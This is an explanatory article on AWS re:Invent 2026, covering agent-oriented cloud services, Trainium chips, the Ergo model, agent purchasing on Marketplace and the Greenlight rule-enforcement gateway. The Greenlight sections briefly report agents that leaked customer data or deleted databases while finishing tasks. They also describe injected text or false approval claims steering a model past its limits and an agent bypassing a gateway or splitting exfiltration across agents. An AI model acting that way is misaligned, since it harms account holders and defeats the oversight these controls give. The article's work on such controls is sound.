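# AWS re:Invent 2026: cloud services for AI agents, new Amazon chips, and Claude in customers' own data centers

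## What is re:Invent, and what did AWS announce there in 2026?

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the part of Amazon that rents out computing power, and re:Invent is its annual conference in Las Vegas for customers and business partners. The 2026 conference opened on November 30, as クラウド Watch reported in *AWSの「re:Invent 2026」が開幕* (2026), and ran until Friday, December 4. AWS presented an AI model that anyone can download, new chips that it designed itself, and many services for AI agents, which are programs that carry out whole tasks with a language model making the decisions. Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, described those agents as the cloud's new customers, and much of what AWS announced builds on that idea.

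### What a cloud provider sells

A cloud provider owns large data centers and rents out the servers and storage in them. A shop that needs twenty extra servers for the week before Christmas can have them within minutes and stop paying when the rush is over. AWS calls its server rental service EC2, each rented server an "instance", and its file storage service S3. It also offers databases, networks and analytics tools. By AWS's count, Step Functions, a tool for chaining services together, can call more than 220 of them.

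Customers can order all this on a web page, but many use software that sends orders through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests between programs. A server starts the same way whoever sends the order, so an AI agent can use the cloud without any new technology, though not necessarily well or safely.

An AI *model* is a program that has learned from many examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its *parameters*, or *weights*, are the numbers that store what it has learned. There are often hundreds of billions of them, and training adjusts them until the model's predictions are good. A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Running a trained model to get an answer is called *inference*. Training is mostly a one-time expense, but inference costs money with every request, so a popular model can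 cost more to run than to train.

Both jobs consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and an *AI accelerator* is a chip that does this very fast. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. AWS rents those out and also makes its own accelerators, called Trainium, through its chip design group, Annapurna Labs. AWS calls a large group of accelerators an "UltraServer" when the links between them are fast enough for them to work together on one model.

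Some models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's leading GPT models, are closed. Their developers keep the weights private, and customers send the models questions over the internet. Other models have *open weights*, meaning the developer publishes them so that anyone with enough hardware can run the model or retrain it on private data. For customers who would rather not run hardware, AWS offers *Amazon Bedrock*, which lets them use models from many developers and pay on their AWS bill. In 2026 AWS expanded its partnership with OpenAI and brought GPT-5.5, a closed model, to Bedrock as a limited preview. By early November AWS had announced GPT-6.1 Terra on Bedrock in its news blog.

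An *agent* uses a model to carry out a task over many steps. Suppose an online shop's checkout page has become slow, and an engineer asks an agent to find out why and fix it. The agent reads the server logs and finds that the database keeps running out of memory. It orders a larger database server through the AWS API, moves the data across and loads the checkout page again to check whether it is still slow. If it is, the agent goes back to the logs. AWS may have sold dozens of rounds of inference, a new server and some storage as a result of the engineer's one request.

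### Where AWS stood beforehand

Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, called AWS the world's largest cloud company. The trade magazine CRN, which published the article, described AWS as a $132 billion company in *AWS re:Invent 2025* (2025) and as a $184 billion company a year later in Haranas (2026), *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up*. Neither article defines the figure, but it is presumably annualized sales, in which case AWS grew by nearly 40 percent between the two conferences.

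Its standing in generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, was weaker. Hof (2026), in *AWS reinvents the cloud for its newest customers*, wrote that observers had seen Amazon as falling behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, "sometimes correctly". The word "Finally" in the title of analyst Hinchcliffe's (2026) *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight* suggests the same judgment. Both men were praising the 2026 announcements, which makes their criticism easier to believe. The two reputations are compatible, because a company can own more servers than anyone else and still depend on other firms for the models its customers most want to run.

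The main launches at re:Invent 2025 included Trainium3 servers, a new general-purpose processor called Graviton5, additions to Amazon's own Nova family of models, and AI Factories, which are AI installations that AWS puts into a customer's existing data center (Nairametrics, *AWS unveils next generation innovations at re:Invent 2025*, 2025). Agents were the theme that year too. Garman predicted that after three to six months on the job "these agents behave like part of your team" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

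AWS released some of these products sooner than others. Trainium3 went on sale at the conference itself, in UltraServers of up to 144 chips. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) puts their computing performance at up to 4.4 times that of the previous generation. Amazon (2025) introduced Graviton5 as a preview, with 192 cores and a claim of up to 25 percent more performance, and opened the first Graviton5 servers to all customers about six months later, in June 2026.

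Trainium4 is taking longer still. AWS had already announced it by the time of Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck* (2025), and at the 2026 conference it was still a plan, though with higher targets. 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) compares the old and new targets. In 2025 AWS aimed for six times Trainium3's computing performance and four times its memory bandwidth. In 2026 it raised those targets to ten times and five times, with delivery in the second half of 2027, at least about nineteen months after the chip was first announced.

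### What AWS announced in 2026

The conference took place at the Venetian Hotel. Agents dominated Garman's opening keynote on Tuesday, December 1, as Kelly (2026) had expected in *AWS re:Invent 2026*. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's work on AI models, custom chips and quantum computing, gave a keynote on the new model and the hardware it runs on. Ruba Borno gave another for AWS's partners, the consultancies and software firms that build on AWS and sell to its customers.

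AWS gives most of its launches a release stage, which often matters more to a customer than the description. A service in general availability, abbreviated "GA" in slides such as AWS's *reCap Summary 2025* (2026), is open to every customer. In a *preview*, some customers can try the service early, often with less capacity or fewer guarantees. In a *limited preview*, AWS restricts who can join.

Amazon also uses "preview" to mean a first look at a future product. Its *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) has a headline that begins "Trainium4 preview", but Garman was showing a chip that no customer can rent yet.

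The release stages in the table below come from Amazon's own pages where those give one. The rest come from CRN's coverage of the launches, which includes reporting by Haranas and two articles by Millward (2026), *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* and *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*. "Unconfirmed" means that the source in the last column names the product without a release stage.

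| Announcement | What it is | Stage at the conference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon's open-weight model for coding and agent work | Available on Bedrock and as a download | Millward |
| Trainium3SR | A system that adds a second kind of chip to Trainium3 for faster inference | Limited preview, through Ergo's "Turbo" mode; more capacity in the new year | Millward |
| Trainium4 | The next Trainium accelerator | Due in production in the second half of 2027 | Haranas |
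| P7 servers | Rented servers with Nvidia's Rubin chips | Available December 1 | Haranas |
| Nitro v7 | AWS's own card for server networking | In use in the new P7 UltraServers | Haranas |
| C9gn | Rented servers with Graviton5 processors | Unconfirmed | Amazon |
| Nitro Sandboxes | Closed-off environments for running code | On AWS's blog by November 16; stage unconfirmed | AWS |
| AWS Greenlight | A service that holds agents to rules the customer writes | Preview | Millward |
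| AWS Context | A shared store of business knowledge for agents | Unconfirmed | Amazon |
| DuckDB in AWS analytics | A query engine that AWS is building into its data services | Amazon Athena first; EMR and Redshift later, with no date | Amazon |
| Bedrock Gateway | An addition to Amazon Bedrock | Unconfirmed | Amazon |
| AWS Amplify, new version | One place for everything an app needs | Unconfirmed | Amazon |
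| AWS Quick, new tools | Amazon's answer to Word, Excel and PowerPoint | Announced just before the keynote; formal stage unconfirmed | Kelly |
| GPT-6 Cyber on Bedrock | OpenAI's model for finding and fixing security flaws | Open to eligible customers | Haranas |
| Claude on customers' premises | Anthropic's models inside a customer's own data center | Unconfirmed | Hof |
| Data-as-a-Service | Outside datasets for sale on AWS Marketplace | Available | Haranas |
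| Demand Center | Marketing tools for partners, now inside AWS's partner portal | Available | Haranas |

Right after the Las Vegas conference, customers could download Ergo or rent Nvidia's newest chips, while Amazon's own newest accelerators were harder to get. AWS presented Trainium3SR as a launch, but customers can use it only through one mode of one model, in a restricted preview, and AWS has not announced a price. DeSantis said that other models would follow. Trainium4 is further from release.

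A few items were also less new than they seemed. Graviton5 had been generally available since June, and in December AWS added another type of server built around it. AWS had included Nitro Sandboxes in its weekly roundup two weeks before the conference opened.

### Where the figures come from

Most of the numbers for these products come from Amazon's press releases, product pages and keynotes. Such figures are usually true of some case, but the reader has to work out which one. For example, Amazon's 2025 release on Trainium3 named six customers, including Anthropic, that were cutting their training and inference costs "by up to 50%" with Trainium chips. The 50% describes only the largest saving among the six, and the other five customers may have saved nearly as much or very little.

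The trade press is better on dates, prices and release stages than on performance. In an article on Ergo, Millward reports that Turbo mode has no price yet, but attributes the speed figures to AWS. Much of the praise comes from AWS partners. Haranas quotes the marketing chief of one partner, Caylent, as saying that the new partner tools gave her a list of sales prospects in under five minutes, when it used to take two weeks. Her praise carries some weight because she has used the tools, but her firm makes its money selling AWS services.

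Independent measurements exist mainly for Ergo. Amazon (2026) put a dagger beside every score that came from an independently run public leaderboard and left the scores from its own test runs unmarked. On AutomationBench-AA, a test of professional work, the scores have daggers, and Ergo reached 70.0, behind the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 73.3. On AI SWE, a set of software tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and ran itself, Ergo led the open-weight models with 65.4 against Kimi's 58.6. Rivals can't have trained on private tests like this one, but nobody outside Amazon can rerun them, and a model that Amazon built is likely to do well on the kind of work Amazon does.

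SemiAnalysis, a research firm that has followed the Trainium line since 2024, has published an outside analysis of the chips. In *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) covered Trainium3SR, Trainium4, Graviton5 and Ergo, and credited Amazon with "impressive momentum" in its hardware. Analysts can check whether a design makes sense and whether the claimed numbers are consistent, but they need a working machine to measure speed. Anyone with enough hardware can already test Ergo, because its weights are public, but ordinary customers won't be able to test Trainium4 before the second half of 2027.

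## What does it mean to treat AI agents as cloud customers?

In his keynote, Garman called the agent "an important new customer that we're listening closely to" (Albertson, *Agents at the center*, 2026). He had made a stronger claim in an earlier interview, calling agents "the super users of the cloud today" (Furrier, *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*, 2026). A year earlier, he had said he expected "billions of agents" (CRN, *AWS Marketplace Gets AI Injection And Huge New Benefits*).

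Calling agents customers could mean that they operate AWS's services, so AWS should design the services with them in mind. It could mean that agents choose and pay for products. Or it could mean that agents cause most of the work AWS's servers do, which is what the term "super users" suggests.

Agents clearly operate AWS services, as the agent that fixed the slow checkout page did. Some can also buy things, because AWS gave them a way to pay in 2026. Only AWS has the numbers needed to tell whether agents cause most of the load.

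### Who the customer is, legally

The customer is still the company or person who opened the AWS account. An agent can't sign a contract or owe money, so the account holder pays for whatever it orders, including anything it orders by mistake. AWS charges Marketplace purchases through the buyer's payer account, which settles an organization's bills. Matt Yanchyshyn, who runs AWS Marketplace, said buyers are also responsible for setting limits on an agent's purchases (Shao, 2026, *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*).

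The money an agent spends can also come from someone who isn't AWS's direct customer. One software developer quoted by Verdict built a research agent on AWS and lets its own customers set the agent's budget for buying market data and news. The budget belongs to those customers, and the agent only decides how to spend it.

That decision is worth a lot to AWS, though. Someone who asks an agent for a working online shop may never find out which database it picked, and if agents tend to pick a rival's database, AWS loses sales without any person having compared the two. In Knight (2026), *AI agents become the new developers AWS must win at re:Invent*, Furrier compared this to the early cloud, when providers competed for developers, and said that now "you gotta win the agents". Furrier is an analyst at theCUBE Research, and theCUBE is a paid media partner of the conference, so he isn't a neutral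 observer. But his argument seems right to the extent that people do leave such choices to agents.

### What agents need that developers don't

In Furrier's comparison, a human analyst sends a query to a database, reads the result and decides what to look at next. An agent can split the same job into hundreds or thousands of queries and run them at the same time. It then combines the results, looks for gaps and sends more queries to fill them. CBINEWS's *当 Agent 成为云端“头号客户”， AWS全栈向智能体原生涅槃* (2026) similarly contrasts people, who send requests seconds or minutes apart, with agents, which send them milliseconds apart.

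Delays matter much more at that pace. An analyst who thinks for a minute between queries will hardly notice whether each one takes two seconds or a tenth of a second. An agent that has to run 500 queries one after another would wait almost 17 minutes at two seconds each, but less than one minute at a tenth of a second. Garman presumably meant this when he said that agents want their computing "in milliseconds".

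クラウド Watch's *AWSがAIエージェント基盤を6層で強化へ、OpenAI「GPT-6 Cyber」のBedrock提供も発表* (2026) reports that AWS is strengthening its agent platform in six layers. Hinchcliffe describes five new parts (the model, shared business knowledge, data access, rules and spending controls) and the hardware beneath them, with identity and developer tools around them. The five parts and the hardware also make six, though AWS may divide the platform differently.

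The model comes up first because an agent calls it at nearly every step. Small differences in price or speed add up over hundreds of steps, and AWS built Ergo for such long tasks.

An agent also needs somewhere to keep what it has learned, because a language model retains nothing between calls unless the surrounding software stores it and sends it back. A task that lasts several days therefore depends on stored notes. It may also depend on facts about the business, such as what the finance department counts as a valid order, and AWS Context is for those facts.

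DuckDB provides data access and suits agents that send many queries at once, because each query has to be quick and cheap.

Agents also work when nobody is watching. If a program keeps failing, a person will usually stop and think, but an agent may retry all night and incur a charge for every attempt. AWS addresses spending with Bedrock Gateway, which Hinchcliffe describes as the platform's financial control. Greenlight handles rules, and Continuum, a security service, now covers agents as well.

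Hardware has to handle bursts of demand and very short sessions. An agent with five ideas for fixing a bug might create five separate environments, test one idea in each for a minute, and delete all but the one that worked. If each environment took a minute to start, startup would take as long as testing. AWS offers Nitro Sandboxes for such environments and recommends its Graviton5 processors for agents' ordinary computing.

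Identity is a problem because companies have usually given permissions to employees or to fixed pieces of software. An agent may exist for ten minutes. If it borrows an employee's login, the company can't easily tell afterwards which of them deleted a file. According to CBINEWS, a new service called IAM for Agents gives each agent its own identity and records its actions in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log. (IAM, short for Identity and Access Management, is AWS's existing permission system.)

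Agents also need product and command descriptions that software can use. A screenshot of a settings page may be enough for a developer, but an agent does better with a precise text description of each command. One common format is the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a program list its functions for a language model to call. AWS added a server for this protocol to its software store in 2025, according to Constellation Research's *AWS Marketplace adds solutions-based offers, Agent Mode*.

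In Quick, AWS's office software, agents and people use the same interface. An agent can edit a file alongside the staff in the new Quick Docs, Sheets and Slides. It has its own cursor, so people can see where it is working, and it can answer comments and make tracked edits for others to review. *AWS Quick's new AI-native productivity tools transform how work gets done* (Thakkar, 2026), written by the AWS vice president responsible for Quick, gives the example of a sales lead who asks an agent to update a slide with feedback that a customer emailed the week before. It also lists 3M, Allianz and BMW among the companies using Quick, but they were using it before AWS announced these tools, so the list doesn't show whether customers like the new ones.

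### How an agent buys software

AWS Marketplace is a store where other companies sell software and services to AWS customers. In 2025 AWS added Agent Mode, a chat interface for finding products and comparing them side by side. According to AWS, customers could then start a purchase or download a proposal to show colleagues. The 2026 version handles more of the purchase, and AWS has added a way for customers' own agents to pay without using the chat interface.

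Yanchyshyn's example, in Shao, is an agent that someone has asked to build a company website. The site needs a login page, and many companies buy their sign-in system from an outside vendor. With the functions that Shao describes and those in Haranas (2026), *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software, Adds Credit Card Checkout*, the purchase could go like this:

1. The company gives the agent a budget and decides which purchases a person must approve. A developer links the agent to Marketplace with two connectors, one for finding products and one for paying. Both belong to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's set of services for running agents.
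2. The agent turns the short request into a longer list of requirements, such as how many people will sign in and whether they need to use existing accounts. It searches Marketplace for products that fit.
3. The agent compares prices and license terms, and it may check the vendor's security documents against the company's requirements.
4. The agent asks the chosen service for access. The service replies that it requires payment and includes instructions for paying. AgentCore pays if the price is within the limit, and the agent gets in with the proof of payment.
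5. The charge appears on the company's ordinary AWS bill.
6. The agent sets up the sign-in system, connects it to the website and tests whether a user can log in.

The payment in step 4 uses x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase developed. Web servers send a numbered status code with each reply, such as 404 for a page that doesn't exist, and code 402 means "payment required". According to SiliconANGLE, an x402 service sends this code with details of how to buy access, and the agent repeats its request once it has proof of purchase. A person would have had to open an account, type in a card number and copy an access key into the program.

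AgentCore could make such payments before the conference. AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) announced the preview in the spring, with agents paying in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. They paid from a wallet at Coinbase or at Privy, which the payments firm Stripe owns. AWS opened the service to all customers in August, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps*. For Marketplace, AWS added payment through the normal AWS bill, so a finance department doesn't have to fund a cryptocurrency wallet to let an agent buy a month of software.

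The agent can buy only some Marketplace products this way; Haranas refers to "select" products. A seller has to register with Marketplace, pass the usual review and add AWS's x402 software to its product. An agent paying by x402 can't buy from a sign-in vendor that hasn't done this, however well its product fits.

### Where people still have to approve

Agent Mode asks a person to confirm the purchase at checkout, but an agent that a developer has connected through AgentCore can pay by itself if the company allows it. This explains why AWS executives describe the launch both as agents buying "100% independently" and as checkout "with a human confirmation". Setup also differs. Agent Mode can install a product in the buyer's AWS environment according to a tailored plan, while a developer's own agent may have to install it through the ordinary APIs.

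Yanchyshyn thinks companies should let agents make small purchases freely. A product manager who asks for a website may not know which sign-in service is best, so Yanchyshyn sees little point in asking them to approve a free trial or a one-month subscription. Bill Fitzgerald of Vanta, a firm that helps companies document their security, expects agents to handle small, frequent purchases alone, but for deals of seven figures or more, he told Shao, "you're always going to have a human in the loop".

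With AgentCore, the developer sets a spending limit for each session, and AWS enforces it in the payment system, outside the model, where the model's output can't change it. This is more reliable than only writing "spend no more than $50" in the agent's instructions, which the model may misread or may ignore because of text on a malicious web page. The service also records every payment. By October, AWS had added time controls, according to EconoTimes.

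Such a limit caps the loss, but an agent can still buy the wrong product within its $50. A limit per session also doesn't cap the number of sessions, so a thousand sessions at $5 each could cost $5,000. A company therefore needs an overall budget too. AWS puts agents' Marketplace purchases under the budgets and controls that the finance team already uses.

Security review may slow buyers down more than payment does. In a June 2026 survey by the review site G2, 39 percent of business software buyers named it the biggest source of delay once they had chosen a vendor. Julia Chen, an AWS vice president, puts the typical review at eight to ten weeks. AWS is working with Vanta and its competitor Drata to let buyers check vendors' security records inside Marketplace. Drata's chief executive, Adam Markowitz, told Shao that one review can involve 50 to 60 requirements, and that an agent reduces weeks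 of emails and spreadsheets to minutes. He sells the product, so "minutes" is probably a favorable case. But his agent quotes the passage behind each conclusion, so a human reviewer can check its work without starting again.

AWS also introduced "express checkout", which lets people in the United States buy some Marketplace software with an email address and a credit card, without an AWS account. It is for people such as finance controllers and legal reviewers, who often have no account and have to ask the IT department for access. Purchases by agents, which AWS announced alongside express checkout, go on an existing AWS bill, so the company behind the agent does need an account.

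### How much do agents use AWS?

AWS does not appear to have published a figure for the share of its traffic or revenue that comes from agents, which weakens the claim about "super users". Garman said in the keynote that AWS sees the most growth in inference, but inference includes chatbots and translation as well as agents. Yanchyshyn said AWS can see in its own data that buyers now describe what they want to build instead of typing keywords, but Shao's article gives no number for this change.

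The available figures mostly count things for sale, which doesn't show how many agents are buying. *Software growth* (Albertson, 2026) reports that Marketplace has more than 3,400 listings tied to AI agents. AWS counted over 10,000 services that agents could find and pay for through a directory run by Coinbase. Chen also said that Marketplace buyers report finding products 70 percent faster and saving 60 percent of procurement time, but she was describing Marketplace in general, and most of those buyers may well have been people.

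One study counted 136.7 million payments settled on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, EconoTimes reported in October. They were worth $44.1 million altogether, or about 32 cents each. The researchers warned that these totals are weak evidence that anyone delivered a service in return. Even if every payment had been a real purchase by an agent through AWS, which is certainly not the case, the sum would equal about 0.02 percent of the $184 billion that CRN gives as AWS's size. A Coinbase executive told Verdict that more agents than humans will soon be making transactions. That may prove true by number of payments, but the payments could still involve very little money.

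The load from AI agents is hard to measure. Hinchcliffe cautions against attributing all automated internet traffic to agents, since it also includes crawlers and other bots. AWS has a similar problem because a request from an agent using an engineer's login can look exactly like one from the engineer's script. If customers widely adopt IAM for Agents, AWS should be able to count agent requests much more accurately.

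### Is this just automation under a new name?

A skeptic could say that AWS's customers have always included software. Programs have ordered servers through its API since EC2 opened in 2006, and for well over a decade customers have had tools that add servers when traffic rises and remove them when it falls. Like agents, these programs work at machine speed, send requests in bursts and run unattended. The web's HTTP standard reserved the code 402 for payments in the 1990s. Garman told the keynote audience that although the architecture of agents may be new, "the underlying hardware is not."

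The objection is largely right about agents as a source of load. A thousand simultaneous queries create the same work for a database whether an agent or a script sends them. More of this traffic is good for AWS's sales and may justify faster servers, but it doesn't make agents a new kind of customer.

The objection is weaker when it comes to choosing services. A script's author decides in advance which services it will call and in what order. An agent gets a goal and works out the steps as it goes, so its owner may not be able to predict which services it will use, what it will buy or how much it will spend. The agent building the website picks a vendor the product manager has never heard of. No ordinary script does that, which is why agents need approval rules, separate identities and spending limits that hold whatever the model decides. Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS,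 described the aim of these controls: "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions."

The difference between agents and older programs is one of degree. Some older programs make choices too. A stock-trading program, for example, decides what to buy within limits its owner sets. And an agent that must follow a fixed list of steps and approved vendors is close to a script with a language model inside. Garman's description fits best when people give agents real discretion, which companies seem hesitant to do. Furrier told Knight that moving agent projects from trials into everyday use had been the biggest problem of the year, because confidence in agents wasn't high enough. Garman made a similar point, saying that if customers can't trust agents to behave as expected, "you are only going to use them for small tasks". This caution is in some tension with the idea that agents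 are already the cloud's super users, unless a fairly small number of companies, perhaps mostly using agents to write code, account for much of the activity.

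## How does AWS propose to keep agents within their permissions?

Neha Rungta's principle is that an agent should pick its plan but not its permissions. Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent may decide to check the delivery records before the order history, or to ask the customer for a photo of the damage. But the shop decides how much money the agent can pay out, and a program other than the language model has to enforce that limit.

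At re:Invent, AWS presented two products that apply this idea. AWS Greenlight checks what an agent tries to do against rules that the company has approved. AWS Continuum, a security service launched in June 2026, now also looks for unregistered agents, responds to live attacks and blocks harmful software components. Greenlight and the additions to Continuum are in preview.

### Why telling the model is not enough

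The simplest way to limit the refund agent is to write "never refund more than $100" in its instructions, but the model may misread or ignore them. It receives the rule as text, along with the customer's emails and the results of earlier steps, and nothing prevents it from requesting a $500 refund. If a customer writes that a manager has already approved $500, the model may request that amount.

An access control doesn't depend on the model, because a separate program checks each request against stored permissions and refuses any request they don't cover. Cash machines enforce daily withdrawal limits in the same way, without relying on customers to remember them. The budgets Shao described for agents' Marketplace purchases are another example.

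Garman argued for stronger controls by saying that an agent that goes wrong in 0.1 percent of its steps has only about a 35 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps, according to Mzekandaba (2026) in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. The exact figure is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent, and it assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the task. Agents can often notice and correct their mistakes, so the true success rate may be higher. Greenlight wouldn't prevent all of these errors. For example, an agent could refund $40 to the wrong customer and still be under the limit.

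Most companies have instead asked people to approve an agent's important steps. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) points out that many users feel this defeats the purpose, because the agents are always waiting for someone. Human approval also isn't very reliable. Shashi Bellamkonda of the research firm Infotech says in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) that people who approve every action start to miss things after a while.

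The press also connected the new controls to security incidents. Albertson writes that breaches and unplanned intrusions made agent security a central topic in 2026, and links to coverage of an attack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Wheatley mentions agents that leaked customer data or deleted important databases while trying to finish a task. AWS justified Continuum by saying that attackers now use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in minutes instead of hours.

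### What AWS already offered

Some of these controls are older than Greenlight. AWS says AgentCore Identity restricts an agent to the services and data that a particular user's permissions cover, so an agent working for a junior clerk can't open payroll files that only the finance director may see. The new IAM for Agents adds a separate identity for each agent. Even with these controls, an agent allowed to issue refunds can issue one that is far too large unless another rule limits the amount.

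AWS added such rules in December 2025 with AgentCore Policy. According to Amazon's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025), it runs outside the agent's code and blocks unauthorized actions. The rules are written in Cedar, a policy language that AWS introduced in 2023. S&P Global (2026) noted that Cedar keeps access rules separate from an application's logic, and that customers could already describe a rule in ordinary language and have AWS's software convert it to Cedar. In April 2026, Microsoft released an open-source toolkit that similarly controls what agents can do.

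Companies can also fix the whole procedure in advance. In November 2026 AWS began letting agents start processes in Step Functions. *AWS, 기업 AI 에이전트에 업무 절차 연결 지원⋯"실행·이력 확인까지"* (최, 2026) gives the example of a refund. The agent supplies an order number and a reason, and Step Functions then checks whether the customer qualifies, asks a manager for approval and pays the money, in that order. The agent can't skip a step. This suits work that a company has already mapped out, while Greenlight is for agents that choose their own steps.

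### How Greenlight works

By default, Greenlight denies an agent access to every tool and network destination, and the team chooses which ones to allow (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). The team also selects material about how the company works, such as written procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from it. Developers can start this process from Kiro, AWS's coding tool, or from Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, by typing "govern my agent".

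Greenlight then translates the rules into mathematical form and analyzes them before they take effect. It flags rules that conflict and looks for ways the agent could reach something outside its approved access. The team can also see which scenarios and which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked. Before a new refund rule affects customers, for example, the team could learn that it would have stopped 300 legitimate refunds last month.

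Once the team approves the rules, Greenlight installs them in a gateway that sits between the agent and its tools. This can be the gateway in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore or Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. The gateway checks each tool call and blocks any that breaks a rule before it reaches the tool. The agent can't see or change the rules.

The agent presumably carries on after a refusal and may try another route, which the gateway also checks. Some cases evidently go to a person, since AWS expects Greenlight to need people less often as its rules improve. Bellamkonda wanted to know what happens when an agent tries something that no rule covers. If the team never opened the tool, the action is denied by default. It is less clear what happens when an agent uses an opened tool in an unexpected way. Greenlight could allow the action, block it or ask someone.

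Teams can later give Greenlight records of the agent's activity, and it will propose changes to the rules. A person has to approve these changes too. Without that approval, the system could loosen its rules whenever they blocked an agent, and they would soon offer little protection.

### What a proof adds to testing

*Automated reasoning* is a branch of computer science that uses mathematical logic to prove what follows from a set of rules, facts and assumptions. A proof covers every case that fits the description, including ones nobody thought of, while a test covers only the cases that were tried.

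Take a shop that wants its agent to refund at most $100 at a time, and only from an account called Refunds. Each request has an amount and an account, and the shop writes this rule:

*Allow a refund if amount ≤ 100 and account = Refunds.*

A tester might try $50, $100, $100.01 and $5,000 with a few accounts, but can't try all 100 million possible amounts from one cent to $1 million with every account.

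A *solver*, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, can check the rule for all 100 million amounts without trying any of them. It looks for a request that the rule allows and the shop doesn't want. The rule allows a request only if the amount is at most 100 and the account is Refunds. The shop doesn't want a request if the amount is more than 100 or the account is something else. No request can meet both sets of conditions, so the rule never allows a request the shop doesn't want.

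Anyone could see the answer here, because the rule nearly repeats the requirement. Now suppose that another department adds a second rule:

*Allow a refund if a manager has approved it.*

The solver now finds a $5,000 request with a manager's approval, which the rules allow but the shop said it didn't want. The shop has to decide whether this is a reasonable exception or a mistake. A careful person would have spotted it with only two rules to check. But LoanLogics, which sells mortgage-auditing software and plans to use Greenlight, has to follow thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks, too many for anyone to compare by hand.

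AWS has used automated reasoning for more than a decade. S3 Block Public Access uses it to check whether any combination of settings would leave stored files open to the internet, and IAM Access Analyzer uses it to tell customers who can reach what in their accounts. Customers already used both before Greenlight's launch, and VentureBeat's *AWS goes beyond prompt level safety with automated reasoning in AgentCore* had covered the method's use for agents a year earlier. Wheatley is therefore wrong that AWS had not used the method in customer services until the day before the launch. A proof is useful because it covers every scenario, which Wheatley misses when he writes that a policy shown to hold in one scenario can be trusted in all of them.

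Before a rule takes effect, Greenlight's solver searches the possible orders in which an agent could call its tools for one that breaks a rule. Rules can depend on what has already happened in a task. The service also finds permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Frank Dickson, principal analyst at Dickson Research, told CBINEWS that checking rules before they reach the agent is real progress.

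### What the proof leaves open

Garman told the keynote audience that the mathematical logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" and that an agent cannot break a rule the company has set. The claim about breaking rules is plausible if every call goes through the gateway, but "no chance of misinterpretation" is too strong, because a language model drafts the rules from company documents and can misread them. If people then approve a bad draft, the proof starts from that faulty rule.

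The shop's rule above is incomplete. It allows a refund of minus $500, since that is less than $100, and a badly written payment tool might treat a negative refund as a charge to the customer. The solver would report no problem, because the shop never said that amounts must be positive. Dickson gives a similar case, where a rule that spells a value one way doesn't cover another spelling. He thinks mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right.

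A rule can also permit an action that the agent takes for a bad reason. Suppose a customer lies about a broken lamp and the agent refunds $80. The amount and account are allowed, so the call goes through. Requiring proof of delivery or a photo would help, but somebody still has to judge whether the story is true. Bellamkonda makes this point about instructions such as using good judgment with upset customers, which can't be turned into a precise rule the way a refund limit can.

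Harmful sequences are a partial exception. An agent that can read customer records and send email has two ordinary permissions that together allow it to mail the records to a stranger. Millward reports that Greenlight identifies such combinations, and the company could then forbid outside email once the agent has opened customer records. Similarly, a rule on the total for the task would stop the refund agent from paying out $5,000 in fifty refunds of $100. But the company still has to say which outcomes it considers harmful, because a plan that breaks no stated rule will pass, however bad the result. Greenlight also does not yet support systems of several agents, where one agent might read the records and pass them to another that sends the email. AWS plans to add this support.

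The proof also assumes that tools correctly report what they did, so if an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the gateway will let a stranger through. The proof can account for who is a manager only if a rule or the tool call contains that information. AWS's permission check covers only the gateway and the running agent that the customer names. An agent with another way out can bypass the gateway, so it also needs a sandbox or the kind of hardware isolation that AWS builds with Nitro. The solver can't answer some questions. Dickson praised AWS for documenting these limits, including how numbers are rounded.

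### How well does Greenlight work in practice?

Nobody outside AWS appears to have published a test of Greenlight. Dickson and Bellamkonda assessed its design and documentation, but that can't show how well it works with a real company's untidy procedures. AWS doesn't appear to have published a price or any figures for accuracy or delay.

The most useful accuracy figure would be how often the drafted rules match what the company meant, since the proof can't correct a wrong rule. Delay matters too, because the gateway checks every call. If each check took ten milliseconds, an agent making 500 calls in a row would take five seconds longer. That would be a minor delay for an agent moving money, but perhaps an annoying one for an agent running quick searches.

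Many companies, including Delta Air Lines, Salesforce and PwC, are interested in Greenlight, but most of them plan to use it or are still evaluating it. Their goals are good reasons to try the product, but don't show that it works. Delta, for instance, wants to verify that its agents follow airline policies. LoanLogics also wants a record of why each decision was made, because, as one of its executives put it, "knowing a loan passed isn't enough".

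Garman told AWS's partners that customers "need your help" to set up these tools. He was speaking to firms that sell such help, but he is probably right. Security, legal and finance staff all have to agree on the rules, and many companies' real policies are in old folders or known only to a few experienced employees. Bellamkonda also pointed out that AWS hasn't published terms for exporting the rules, so a company may find it hard to move its rules to another provider.

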